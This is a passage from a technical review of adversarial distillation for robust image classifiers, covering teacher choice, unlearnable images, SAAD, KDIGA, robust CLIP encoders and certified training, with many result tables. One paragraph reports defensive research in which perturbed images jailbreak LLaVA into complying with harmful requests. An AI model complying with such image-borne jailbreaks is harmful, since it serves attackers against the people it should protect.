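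Their results for models of equal size mostly fit this account. With a WideResNet-34-10 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, the automatic settings raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.29% to 54.17% at the best checkpoint and from 46.04% to 53.71% at the last. With TRADES as the base method and a ResNet-18, the gain was 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but only 0.25 at the best checkpoint, perhaps because TRADES already uses soft targets.

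### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues found in 2021 that a more robust teacher provides better soft labels only up to a point. As they moved to larger and stronger teachers, the student's robustness first rose and then fell, an effect they called robust saturation. They attributed it to the gap in capacity between the two networks. If they are right, a teacher of the same size as the student would be an attractive choice.

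*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) shows that size can't be the whole explanation. Lee and Chung used RSLAD to distill public CIFAR-10 models into a ResNet-18. The last column shows how far the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best checkpoint to its last.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's overfitting |
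|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-34-10 (LTD) | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |

The smallest teacher produced the least robust student, and a teacher seven times its size produced a student almost ten points more robust. The teachers' own robustness did not predict their students' robustness, since the least robust of the four teachers produced the most robust student. In the same study, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, so two of the four teachers made their students less robust than training without a teacher.

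Those two teachers were much more confident than the others about images made by attacking the student. To test whether confidence caused the problem, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the output of Rebuffi and colleagues' network. They then trained students on different halves of CIFAR-10 and compared the students' predictions under attack. The more of the true label the target contained, the more the students disagreed, which means their predictions depended more on which images they had trained on. Lee and Chung call this disagreement adversarial variance. Across teachers, students with higher adversarial variance also showed more robust overfitting.

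### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung trace the harm to particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four kinds of teacher. They attacked each network's best checkpoint with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 training images. The robustly unlearnable set for an architecture contains the images that all 60 networks misclassified under this attack, and the learnable set contains those that all 60 classified correctly.

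This table gives the size of both sets, along with the number of images on which networks trained by a single method consistently failed.

| Architecture | Adversarial training | ARD, LTD teacher | Unlearnable set | Learnable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 13,898 | 11,926 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,464 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,816 | 9,744 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
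| WideResNet-34-10 | 2,608 | 9,682 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The set shrinks as networks grow, which Lee and Chung take as evidence that small networks lack the capacity to represent some robust features. It also depends on the attack. For a ResNet-18 it contains 38 images at a limit of 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. On CIFAR-100, the set falls from 14,727 images for MobileNetV2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. (The CIFAR-100 figures for WideResNet-34-10 are identical to those for CIFAR-10, which may be a copying error.)

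The set of images that every network gets wrong is smaller for a WideResNet-34-10 than for a ResNet-18, but capacity is probably not the only reason. With the LTD teacher, the WideResNet-34-10 failed on almost as many images as the ResNet-18, although it has four times as many parameters. The large drop appears with plain adversarial training, where a wide network may have memorised more of the images by the time it reaches its best checkpoint. The set of images that every network gets right is also smaller for the WideResNet-34-10, so the learnable set doesn't grow with the network.

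The best evidence that these images cause overfitting comes from a test with random labels. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, left the other labels alone and adversarially trained a ResNet-18. By the end, the network predicted the shuffled labels of nearly all these images even under attack, so it must have memorised them. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels, so the correct labels of the unlearnable images apparently helped this network no more than random ones. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead, test accuracy dropped severely.

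This makes the unlearnable-set explanation similar to the label-noise account. But Dong and colleagues hold that the attack distorts the labels of all images to some degree, whereas Lee and Chung trace most of the problem to about a tenth of CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, and which images cause it depends on the network.

They also replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a smaller training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting under plain adversarial training worsened as this share grew. However, the size of the unlearnable set does not predict overfitting across architectures. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 without a teacher lost 6.3 points under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, and a ResNet-18 lost 5.9, although the wide network's unlearnable set is less than a third as large. Wide networks may overfit about as much despite having fewer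 such images because they memorise each one more easily.

Memorisation barely affects accuracy on unattacked images. Between its best and last checkpoints, Lee and Chung's adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gained it on 3.3%. The last checkpoint still correctly classified more than 95% of the images on which it had lost robustness when they were not attacked.

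### How a confident teacher causes memorisation

Lee and Chung explain the teacher's role with a small mathematical model. Each image has one of two labels and consists of several patches. One patch contains a robust feature that indicates the label, and the others contain random noise. Most images have a feature that the student can learn, but a few have a different feature that the student can't detect. The student is a two-layer network.

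Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident about the learnable images. The "bad" teacher can also detect the other feature, so it is confident about the unlearnable images too. The "good" teacher can't detect that feature, so it gives each label a probability of one half on those images.

Let *z* be the student's logit for the correct label and *m* the teacher's, so that zero means complete uncertainty. If σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, the gradient of the distillation loss is

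$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\sigma(m)$$

On an unlearnable image, the student's logit starts close to 0 because the student detects no feature and has not yet fitted the noise. The gradients at the start and after the student has raised its logit to 1 are as follows.

| Teacher's probability for the correct label | Gradient at *z* = 0 | Gradient at *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 (confident) | −0.50 | −0.27 |
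| 0.73 (fairly sure) | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.5 (uncertain) | 0 | +0.23 |

Training raises the logit when the gradient is negative. With the confident teacher, training therefore keeps pushing the student toward the correct label, but the student can use only the noise in that image, so its weights move toward that noise pattern. With the uncertain teacher, the gradient starts at zero. If the student begins to fit the noise, the gradient becomes positive and training lowers the logit again.

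On images where the teacher is confident, its output gives the same gradient as a one-hot label, so distillation is nearly the same as adversarial training without a teacher.

The theorems describe the result of this process at the end of training. In all cases, the student learns the robust feature it can detect. If the training set has no unlearnable images, the student's robust error on new learnable images approaches zero. If it has even a few, a student trained on one-hot labels or with the confident teacher memorises the noise in at least one of them. Its robust error is then about one half or more, no better than guessing, because an attacker can add the memorised noise to a new image and override the robust feature. With the uncertain teacher, the robust error approaches zero even when training runs for longer than the other students need to memorise the noise.

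The model relies on strong assumptions. Lee and Chung force the student to ignore the second feature, whereas a real network might learn it partly or late. The theorems also assume that the dimension of each patch is at least roughly the square of the number of training images, and CIFAR is far from meeting this condition. During training, the attacker can change only the patch with the feature. This makes the failure easier to produce, because a real attack would also disturb the noise and make it harder to memorise. However, real networks do fit nearly all the unlearnable images under attack.

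A simulation with 200 images and patches of 100 dimensions, well outside the range the theorems cover, had the same outcome. Training with either one-hot labels or the confident teacher gave perfect robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy collapsed on new ones. Training with the uncertain teacher prevented the collapse.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

To test the prediction on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung distilled two teachers into ResNet-18 students with five methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its average entropy on attacked unlearnable images, which can range from 0 to 2.30 with ten classes. The low-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-70-16, averaged 0.059, and the high-entropy teacher, the WideResNet-34-20 trained with LTD, averaged 1.882. The high-entropy teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.71%, compared with 66.10% for the low-entropy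 teacher. IGDM, the last method in the table, also transfers information about the teacher's gradients.

| Method | Student of low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Student of high-entropy teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Clean accuracy averaged 84.33% for the low-entropy teacher's students and 85.10% for the others.

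These figures come from the end of training, so they overstate the difference for anyone who stops early. Under 20-step PGD, the low-entropy teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 points after their best checkpoint, while the high-entropy teacher's students lost 0.5, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 5.8 points at the best checkpoints to 12.5 at the end. Even the high-entropy teacher's students were on average only about as robust as Wu, Wang and Chen's best TRADES checkpoint trained without a teacher (50.10%), though the AdaAD and IGDM students were two to three points above it.

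Lee and Chung propose choosing teachers by their entropy on the unlearnable set. Training 60 networks to find the set would take a lot of compute, so they use a single adversarially trained network instead, take the training images it misclassifies at its best checkpoint, and measure each candidate teacher's entropy on attacked versions of those images. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between this entropy and the student's robust accuracy was above 0.9. A teacher's own clean and robust accuracies did not predict whether it was a good teacher.

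The four teachers in the saturation table follow the same pattern. Their entropies were 1.91 for the LTD network, 1.58 for the network from Rebuffi and colleagues, 0.87 for the WideResNet-94-16 and 0.20 for the WideResNet-28-10, and their students' robustness ranked in the same order. When Lee and Chung repeated the experiment with a limit of 2/255, at which the unlearnable set nearly vanishes, the students' robust accuracies differed by at most two percentage points, compared with almost 14 at 8/255.

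A correlation can't show that uncertainty about the unlearnable images in particular matters, since a teacher that is uncertain about them may be uncertain about most attacked images. Also, the criterion measures the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image, while ARD, RSLAD and the mathematical model use its output on the clean image.

### What changes when the teacher is the same size

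Lee and Chung counted unlearnable images by training wide students, but the student accuracies they report are for ResNet-18, mostly with much larger teachers. Applying their explanation to equal-size distillation therefore takes some inference.

The unlearnable set contains images that every tested network of an architecture misclassifies under attack at its best checkpoint. A teacher with the same architecture and similar training, also stopped at its best checkpoint, should misclassify nearly all of them too. It is therefore unlikely to be confidently right about images its student can't learn, as a larger teacher can be. It could be confidently wrong, but adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, so it will probably be uncertain about the images where uncertainty helps the student. This would explain why a ResNet-18 taught by the best checkpoint of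 a ResNet-18 overfitted less than one trained without a teacher.

Using the last checkpoint of the same training run as the teacher made overfitting worse, even though it had the same capacity as the student. By then it had probably memorised the unlearnable images, as the network in the random-label test did, so it could be confident about them without having learned any robust feature. The theorems don't cover this teacher, because they assume that neither teacher relies on noise from individual training images. The gradient calculation still applies, because it depends only on how confident the teacher is. A teacher that has memorised the images should therefore put the same pressure on its student.

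That extension explains only part of the result. A confident teacher should do about as much harm as a one-hot label, but the student taught by the last checkpoint overfitted more than a network trained on one-hot labels. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes may also contain errors it memorised, but no experiment here separates the effect of those errors from the effect of its confidence.

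A teacher with the same architecture as its student also isn't necessarily uncertain. The WideResNet-28-10 in the saturation table, trained on many generated images, was very confident about the images that a ResNet-18 can't learn. Its students with the same architecture consistently failed on 2,713 training images, close to the 2,816 for plain adversarial training, so this teacher acted much like one-hot labels. The WideResNet-34-10 trained with LTD is far less confident, and its students with the same architecture failed on 9,682 images, compared with 2,608 for plain adversarial training. These counts are for training images, so they don't show which student was more robust on new ones.

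The explanation also casts some doubt on label mixing, which AKD and ADR both use. Dong and colleagues recommend adding the true label where the teacher is wrong, but a same-size teacher is also wrong on the unlearnable images, where the random-label test suggests that the label only encourages memorisation. Adding a small amount of the label may do little damage. In the two-class model, an uncertain teacher with a weight of 0.8 gives a target of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the gradient at a student logit of 0 is −0.10, a fifth of what a one-hot label would produce. That damage could be acceptable if the label corrects the teacher's mistakes on images that the student can learn.

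### Giving less weight to images the teacher is sure about

Instead of replacing an overconfident teacher, one can use less of its advice. Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), the method in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, multiplies the distillation loss for each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version:

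$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p(x_i')\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(x_i,x_i')$$

Here *H* is the entropy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing distillation method (IGDM in the experiments). If the teacher is almost certain about an attacked image, that image has almost no influence on the student.

The weight is a proxy for whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Lee and Chung define an attack as transferring if it makes the teacher's output more like its output under an attack designed for the teacher than like its output on the clean image. With the 366-million-parameter teacher, only 20% of attacks on the RSLAD student transferred, compared with 98% for the LTD teacher. Testing for transfer directly takes more computation because it requires attacking the teacher as well. The weight uses entropy instead because attacks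 that affect the teacher usually also make it less certain.

A variant called SAAD-C uses the images that SAAD neglects by adding a loss for matching the teacher on clean images. It gives this loss more weight on images where the teacher is confident under attack.

These are the results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. The first two teachers are confident and the third is not.

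| Teacher | IGDM | SAAD | SAAD-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 84.75% / 44.94% | 84.27% / 50.34% | 85.54% / 50.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 85.67% / 44.76% | 83.69% / 50.35% | 86.39% / 49.72% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (LTD) | 85.31% / 52.55% | 85.78% / 52.69% | – |

With the confident teachers, SAAD raised robustness by more than five points over IGDM, and SAAD-C kept most of that gain and also improved clean accuracy. With the LTD teacher, weighting made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, SAAD raised robust accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% and clean accuracy from 56.36% to 59.11%. On TinyImageNet, it raised robustness by only 0.9 points.

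SAAD therefore repairs most of the damage that an overconfident teacher causes, but choosing a different teacher worked better. Plain IGDM with the LTD teacher beat SAAD by more than two points of robust accuracy, even though SAAD's teacher was 16 points more robust than the LTD teacher. The SAAD students of the two confident teachers were only about as robust as the same TRADES checkpoint, though SAAD-C had 2.6 to 3.4 points more clean accuracy.

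All the teachers in these comparisons are larger than their students. In principle, the same weighting could help with an overfitted teacher of the same size, because it would reduce the influence of images the teacher had memorised. But a badly overfitted teacher is confident about nearly all its training images, so its entropy might no longer distinguish the learnable ones from the memorised ones. Using the teacher's best checkpoint avoids this problem and requires no change to the loss.

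## ImageNet, vision transformers, pretrained models and certified training

Most equal-size experiments use convolutional networks and 32×32-pixel images. Exceptions include Low Temperature Distillation, which had a mixed result with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and ADR, which improved robustness by one to two points on TinyImageNet. Larger images make adversarial training slower, and large models usually start from pretrained weights, so researchers working with them have changed both what the student copies and how they use the teacher.

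### Matching the teacher's input gradients

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, avoid attacking images during training altogether. In their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), the student minimises

$$\lambda_1 H\big(y,q(x)\big)+\lambda_2T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}(x),p^{(T)}(x)\big)+\lambda_3\big\|\nabla_x H(y,q(x))-\nabla_x H(y,p(x))\big\|_2$$

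The first two terms are ordinary distillation on clean images. The third compares the two networks' input gradients, which show how much each pixel affects the loss on the true label.

Two networks can give a clean image the same probabilities and still react very differently to an attack. For a small perturbation limit ε, an attacker can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient. If that sum is 20 for the teacher and 400 for the student, an attack with ε = 0.005 can raise the teacher's loss by about 0.1 and the student's by about 2. Matching the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs removes this difference.

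Shao and colleagues prove that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher on the training images if the student reduces the loss to exactly zero on every image and the networks are linear throughout the region in which the teacher is robust. Linearity makes matching gradients sufficient, because two linear functions with the same value and slope at one point are equal everywhere.

The first of these assumptions is impossible to meet, although the paper calls them mild. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the student gives the true class all the probability, which requires infinite logits. The student would also have to match the teacher exactly, so the teacher could not make any mistakes on the training set.

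A second theorem drops both conditions and bounds the difference between the student's and teacher's losses under attack. The bound is the sum of the two clean losses, the gradient mismatch multiplied by ε, and a measure of each network's nonlinearity. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's nonlinearity term alone was 4.9 with KDIGA and 10.3 with ordinary distillation. A network can misclassify an image once its loss passes 0.69, so the bound is too large to guarantee robustness in either case, although students with smaller values tended to be more robust.

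### ImageNet and vision transformers

For ImageNet, the main teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on attacks with a limit of 4/255. Shao and colleagues tested its students on 1,000 images with 40-step PGD at smaller limits, including 0.003 and 0.01 for pixel values from 0 to 1. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, 0.003 is less than one level and 0.01 is about two and a half levels. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention instead of convolutions.

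| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 0.003 | PGD, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the teacher | 26 million | 63.1% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 student | 12 million | 54.2% | 37.5% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50 student | 26 million | 58.8% | 42.2% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-101 student | 45 million | 60.3% | 44.7% | 12.7% |
| ViT-S/16 student, pretrained | 22 million | 77.7% | 50.4% | 11.1% |
| ViT-S/16, no teacher | 22 million | 77.6% | 24.6% | 1.0% |

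The student with the same architecture as the teacher did worse than the teacher on every measure, by 4 points of clean accuracy and 37 points of robust accuracy at the larger perturbation limit. Even the ResNet-101 student, which was nearly twice the size of its teacher, did only slightly better, so limited capacity was probably not the problem. The gradient at the clean image gives little information about the loss farther from that image, which would explain why the gap widens as the limit grows.

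The vision transformer, which is about as large as its teacher, is the more encouraging case. It doubled its robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.003 without losing any clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at the same limit, its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 32.6%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher. (The paper's text gives a lower starting accuracy, but its table lists that figure for a ResNet-18.) At a limit of 0.01, its robust accuracy was only 1.1%. Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune the same transformer with adversarial training and no teacher, so the result doesn't show that distillation works better than that.

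They also report students that are more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 taught by a conventionally trained ViT-S/16, about twice its size, had 25.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003, compared with 6.0% for the teacher. The student's clean accuracy was 60.0%, down from 68.7% when trained without a teacher. Since the teacher had little robustness to transfer, the gradient term may work mainly by keeping the student's own gradients small. The comparison doesn't include a gradient penalty without a teacher, which would test this explanation.

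The paper's most dramatic example, with a DeiT-S/16 transformer as the teacher, is hard to trust. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, this teacher had 48.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.4% under AutoAttack, and the paper's two tables give different values for its clean accuracy.

Shao and colleagues tested KDIGA on CIFAR-10 only for compression, from a WideResNet trained with TRADES to a MobileNetV2. The KDIGA student had 93.03% clean accuracy and 17.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, close to ARD's 91.65% and 20.73%. But they gave the true-label term on clean images half the weight in ARD's loss, although they found, as Goldblum and colleagues had, that ARD is more robust without that term. Adding gradient alignment to ARD helped in this set-up, where the best combination had 90.67% clean and 27.50% robust accuracy.

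### The original model as the teacher

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of texts such as "A photo of a cat", so it can handle classes it was never trained to predict. Other systems, including the vision-language model LLaVA, feed the image encoder's embeddings to a language model.

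The encoder has no resistance to attack, and making it robust risks breaking everything built on it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore keep a frozen copy of the original encoder as the teacher. Their method, FARE, starts the student from the same weights and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

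where φ is the student's embedding. PGD looks for the change that moves the student's embedding furthest from the original's clean embedding, and training pulls it back. This is close to BGAT, which matches a clean-trained teacher's logits, except that FARE matches embeddings and uses no labels, even in the attack. The teacher contributes its accuracy, and the attacks contribute the robustness.

If the loss reached zero, the student would give every permitted perturbation of an image the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean image. Systems that use the encoder could then switch to the robust version without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small shift in an image's embedding can't change CLIP's classification scores much. These scores are cosine similarities between image and text embeddings. If an image embedding has length 20 and fine-tuning moves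 it by 1, each score changes by at most 0.1.

The natural comparison for FARE is TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same encoder with adversarial training on ImageNet labels. TeCoA's loss compares images only with the text embeddings of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the encoder for everything else. FARE's teacher and student are both ViT-L/14 encoders with about 300 million parameters. Both methods trained for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. Schlarmann and colleagues measured robust accuracy with two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. The cells below give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255.

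| Encoder and training limit | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% / 62.3% / 37.3% | 60.0% / 43.6% / 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% / 46.1% / 16.6% | 67.0% / 43.1% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% / 60.6% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 42.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% / 52.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 45.9% / 32.4% |

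TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's labels, is clearly better on ImageNet. On the other datasets, FARE has about seven points more clean accuracy, whether both models are trained at 2/255 or at 4/255. It is somewhat less robust than TeCoA when both are trained at 2/255, but no less robust when both are trained at 4/255. The fairest comparison is probably between FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255, because their clean accuracies on those datasets are nearly equal. In that comparison, FARE's robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher against attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points higher against attacks at 4/255.

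A copy of the original model is therefore a useful teacher if the student must keep working on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The student still loses some accuracy in becoming robust. When trained at 4/255, it is 12 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images from those datasets.

FARE also outperforms TeCoA in LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into the 7-billion-parameter version without retraining the rest of the model, then averaged the scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The average was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, the last two both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages fell to 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0 respectively.

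*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) returns to using text as a guide. It criticises how existing methods attack images during fine-tuning and proposes QT-AFT, which trains CLIP with guidance from higher-quality text. Because QT-AFT changes the text supervision, it provides only indirect evidence about the value of an equal-size teacher.

### Jailbreaks and language models

An altered image can also make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests with images from a published jailbreaking attack. With image changes limited to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using the original encoder, 15 using FARE and 14 using TeCoA. At 64/255, the counts were 36, 23 and 23. TeCoA isn't trained to match the original encoder and protects just as well, so the protection comes from adversarial training rather than distillation. Schlarmann and colleagues call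 this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

The test leaves the language model untouched because the attack comes through the image. Someone attacking text can't shift a word by 8/255, as they could a pixel. Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that discrete tokens and word-by-word generation make it hard to apply methods from computer vision. The thesis discusses distillation as one way to train more robust language models, but its main results are for other defences, such as groups of different models that vote on an answer. These results don't show whether a teacher of equal size would make a language model more resistant to adversarial prompts.

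### What a certificate guarantees

AutoAttack can show only that four attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation limit alters the network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a program called a verifier certifies. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

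The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and bounds, layer by layer, the values each neuron can take. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no allowed change to the pixels can make the model misclassify the image.

These ranges are often far too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same value *x*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Stronger verifiers narrow the ranges by splitting the problem into cases, but the computation this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They usually run out of time on adversarially trained networks, even when those networks are robust.

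Certified training makes the network easier to verify. Training only on the worst-case loss from interval bound propagation (IBP) greatly reduces clean accuracy, so the best recent methods combine it with ordinary adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the two losses.

### Distillation in certified training

Two papers from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student, a seven-layer convolutional network. The first, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), presents CC-Dist, which adds a term to an existing certified training method, CC-IBP. The term pulls the student's internal features toward the teacher's features on the clean image. It applies both to the student's features under a PGD attack and to the range that IBP computes for the student's features.

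De Palma trained every network six times with the teacher and six times without it, so this is one of the clearest tests of an equal-size teacher. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and limit | No teacher (CC-IBP) | Same-size teacher (CC-Dist) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 69.03% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 70.62% / 64.43% |
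| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 36.06% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 36.40% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 30.00% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 32.30% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 16.75% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 18.35% / 14.12% |

All three accuracies rose by more than chance would explain at the small limits, but only clean accuracy did so at 8/255. Distillation also improved three other certified training methods at the small limits, although their gains in certified accuracy were less consistent.

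In June, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a simpler method, AD-CERT, which distils the teacher's probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term is the ARD loss without the true label, at temperature 1 and with the teacher's output as the first argument of the divergence. The second is the usual IBP loss on the true label, which does not use the teacher. Replacing the teacher's output with a one-hot label gives MTL-IBP, so MTL-IBP is the right baseline. The table gives clean and certified accuracy.

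| Dataset and limit | MTL-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but it beats training without a teacher by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three networks with each method. Certified accuracy averaged 35.78% with AD-CERT and 35.05% with MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP results varied by 0.90 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy under AutoAttack, from 35.42% to 36.75%, is more convincing.

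The four-point rise in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet is also doubtful. De Palma's own runs of MTL-IBP reached 41.20% clean accuracy without a teacher, which is higher than AD-CERT's, though their certified accuracy was lower, at 26.37%.

The largest gain reported in the abstract, 5.40 points, is over CC-Dist, not over training without distillation. It comes from a rerun on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in which AD-CERT had 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.80%. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, so most of the gap comes from CC-Dist's lower accuracy in the rerun. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

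In both papers, the student is easier to certify than its teacher but worse on nearly every other measure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT student had 53.69% clean accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.55% and 41.99% for its teacher. The verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image. The proofs did not finish, so this result does not show that the teacher was fragile.

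Using a robust teacher makes only a small difference. When Melis and colleagues used a teacher trained only on clean images, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.85% to 35.37%, still above the 34.80% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher. Showing the robust teacher the attacked image, as AKD does, lowered certified accuracy more, to 35.03%, and reduced clean accuracy by almost two points. These differences are small and come from single networks, but De Palma also found that clean-trained teachers gave worse results.

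### The same teachers without certification

Melis and colleagues also removed the certified part and ran plain distillation on CIFAR-10, again with the seven-layer network as both teacher and student. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at the limit used in training.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 88.67% / 72.41% | 78.95% / 42.48% |
| Student, clean images only | 89.89% / 30.72% | 81.32% / 0.52% |
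| Student, AD-CERT's distillation term alone | 88.64% / 73.62% | 77.08% / 41.64% |
| Student, RSLAD | 87.88% / 73.32% | 76.47% / 42.38% |
| Student, feature matching | 89.52% / 73.55% | 78.95% / 37.49% |

At 2/255, every student that trained on attacked images was about a point more robust than its teacher, and the one that matched features also gained almost a point of clean accuracy. At 8/255, none of them beat the teacher on robustness or clean accuracy. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on images that a network can't learn robustly. Lee and Chung found far fewer of these images for a ResNet-18 at 2/255 than at 8/255, so distillation should have helped less at the smaller limit. However, the table doesn't include repeated runs, and Lee and Chung didn't test this network.

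The student trained only on clean images had almost no robustness at 8/255, whereas Goldblum and colleagues' equal-size ResNet-18 student, also trained only on clean images, kept most of its teacher's robustness. The two experiments used different networks, temperatures and attacks, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap, but sharing an architecture with a robust teacher is evidently not enough to make a student robust.

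## Distillation compared with more data, larger models and longer training

Training a teacher the same size as the student can double the compute needed to produce a robust model. This is worthwhile only if using the same extra compute for longer training, a larger model or more images would improve robustness less.

### What a teacher costs

Maroto and colleagues count ordinary training as 1 unit of computation, single-step adversarial training as 2 and seven-step PGD training as 8. The student also needs the teacher's output for every image. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of an ordinary training step, so querying the teacher once per image adds about 0.3 units. The totals below assume that all networks are the same size and train for equally long unless stopped early.

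| Set-up | Teacher | Student | Queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| LTD, clean-trained teacher | 1 | 8 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| AKD, single-step teacher | 2 | 8 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| AKD, PGD teacher stopped at epoch 30 of 50 | 4.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 13.1 |
| AKD, PGD teacher trained in full | 8 | 8 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| AKD, four single-step teachers | 8 | 8 | 1.3 | 17.3 |
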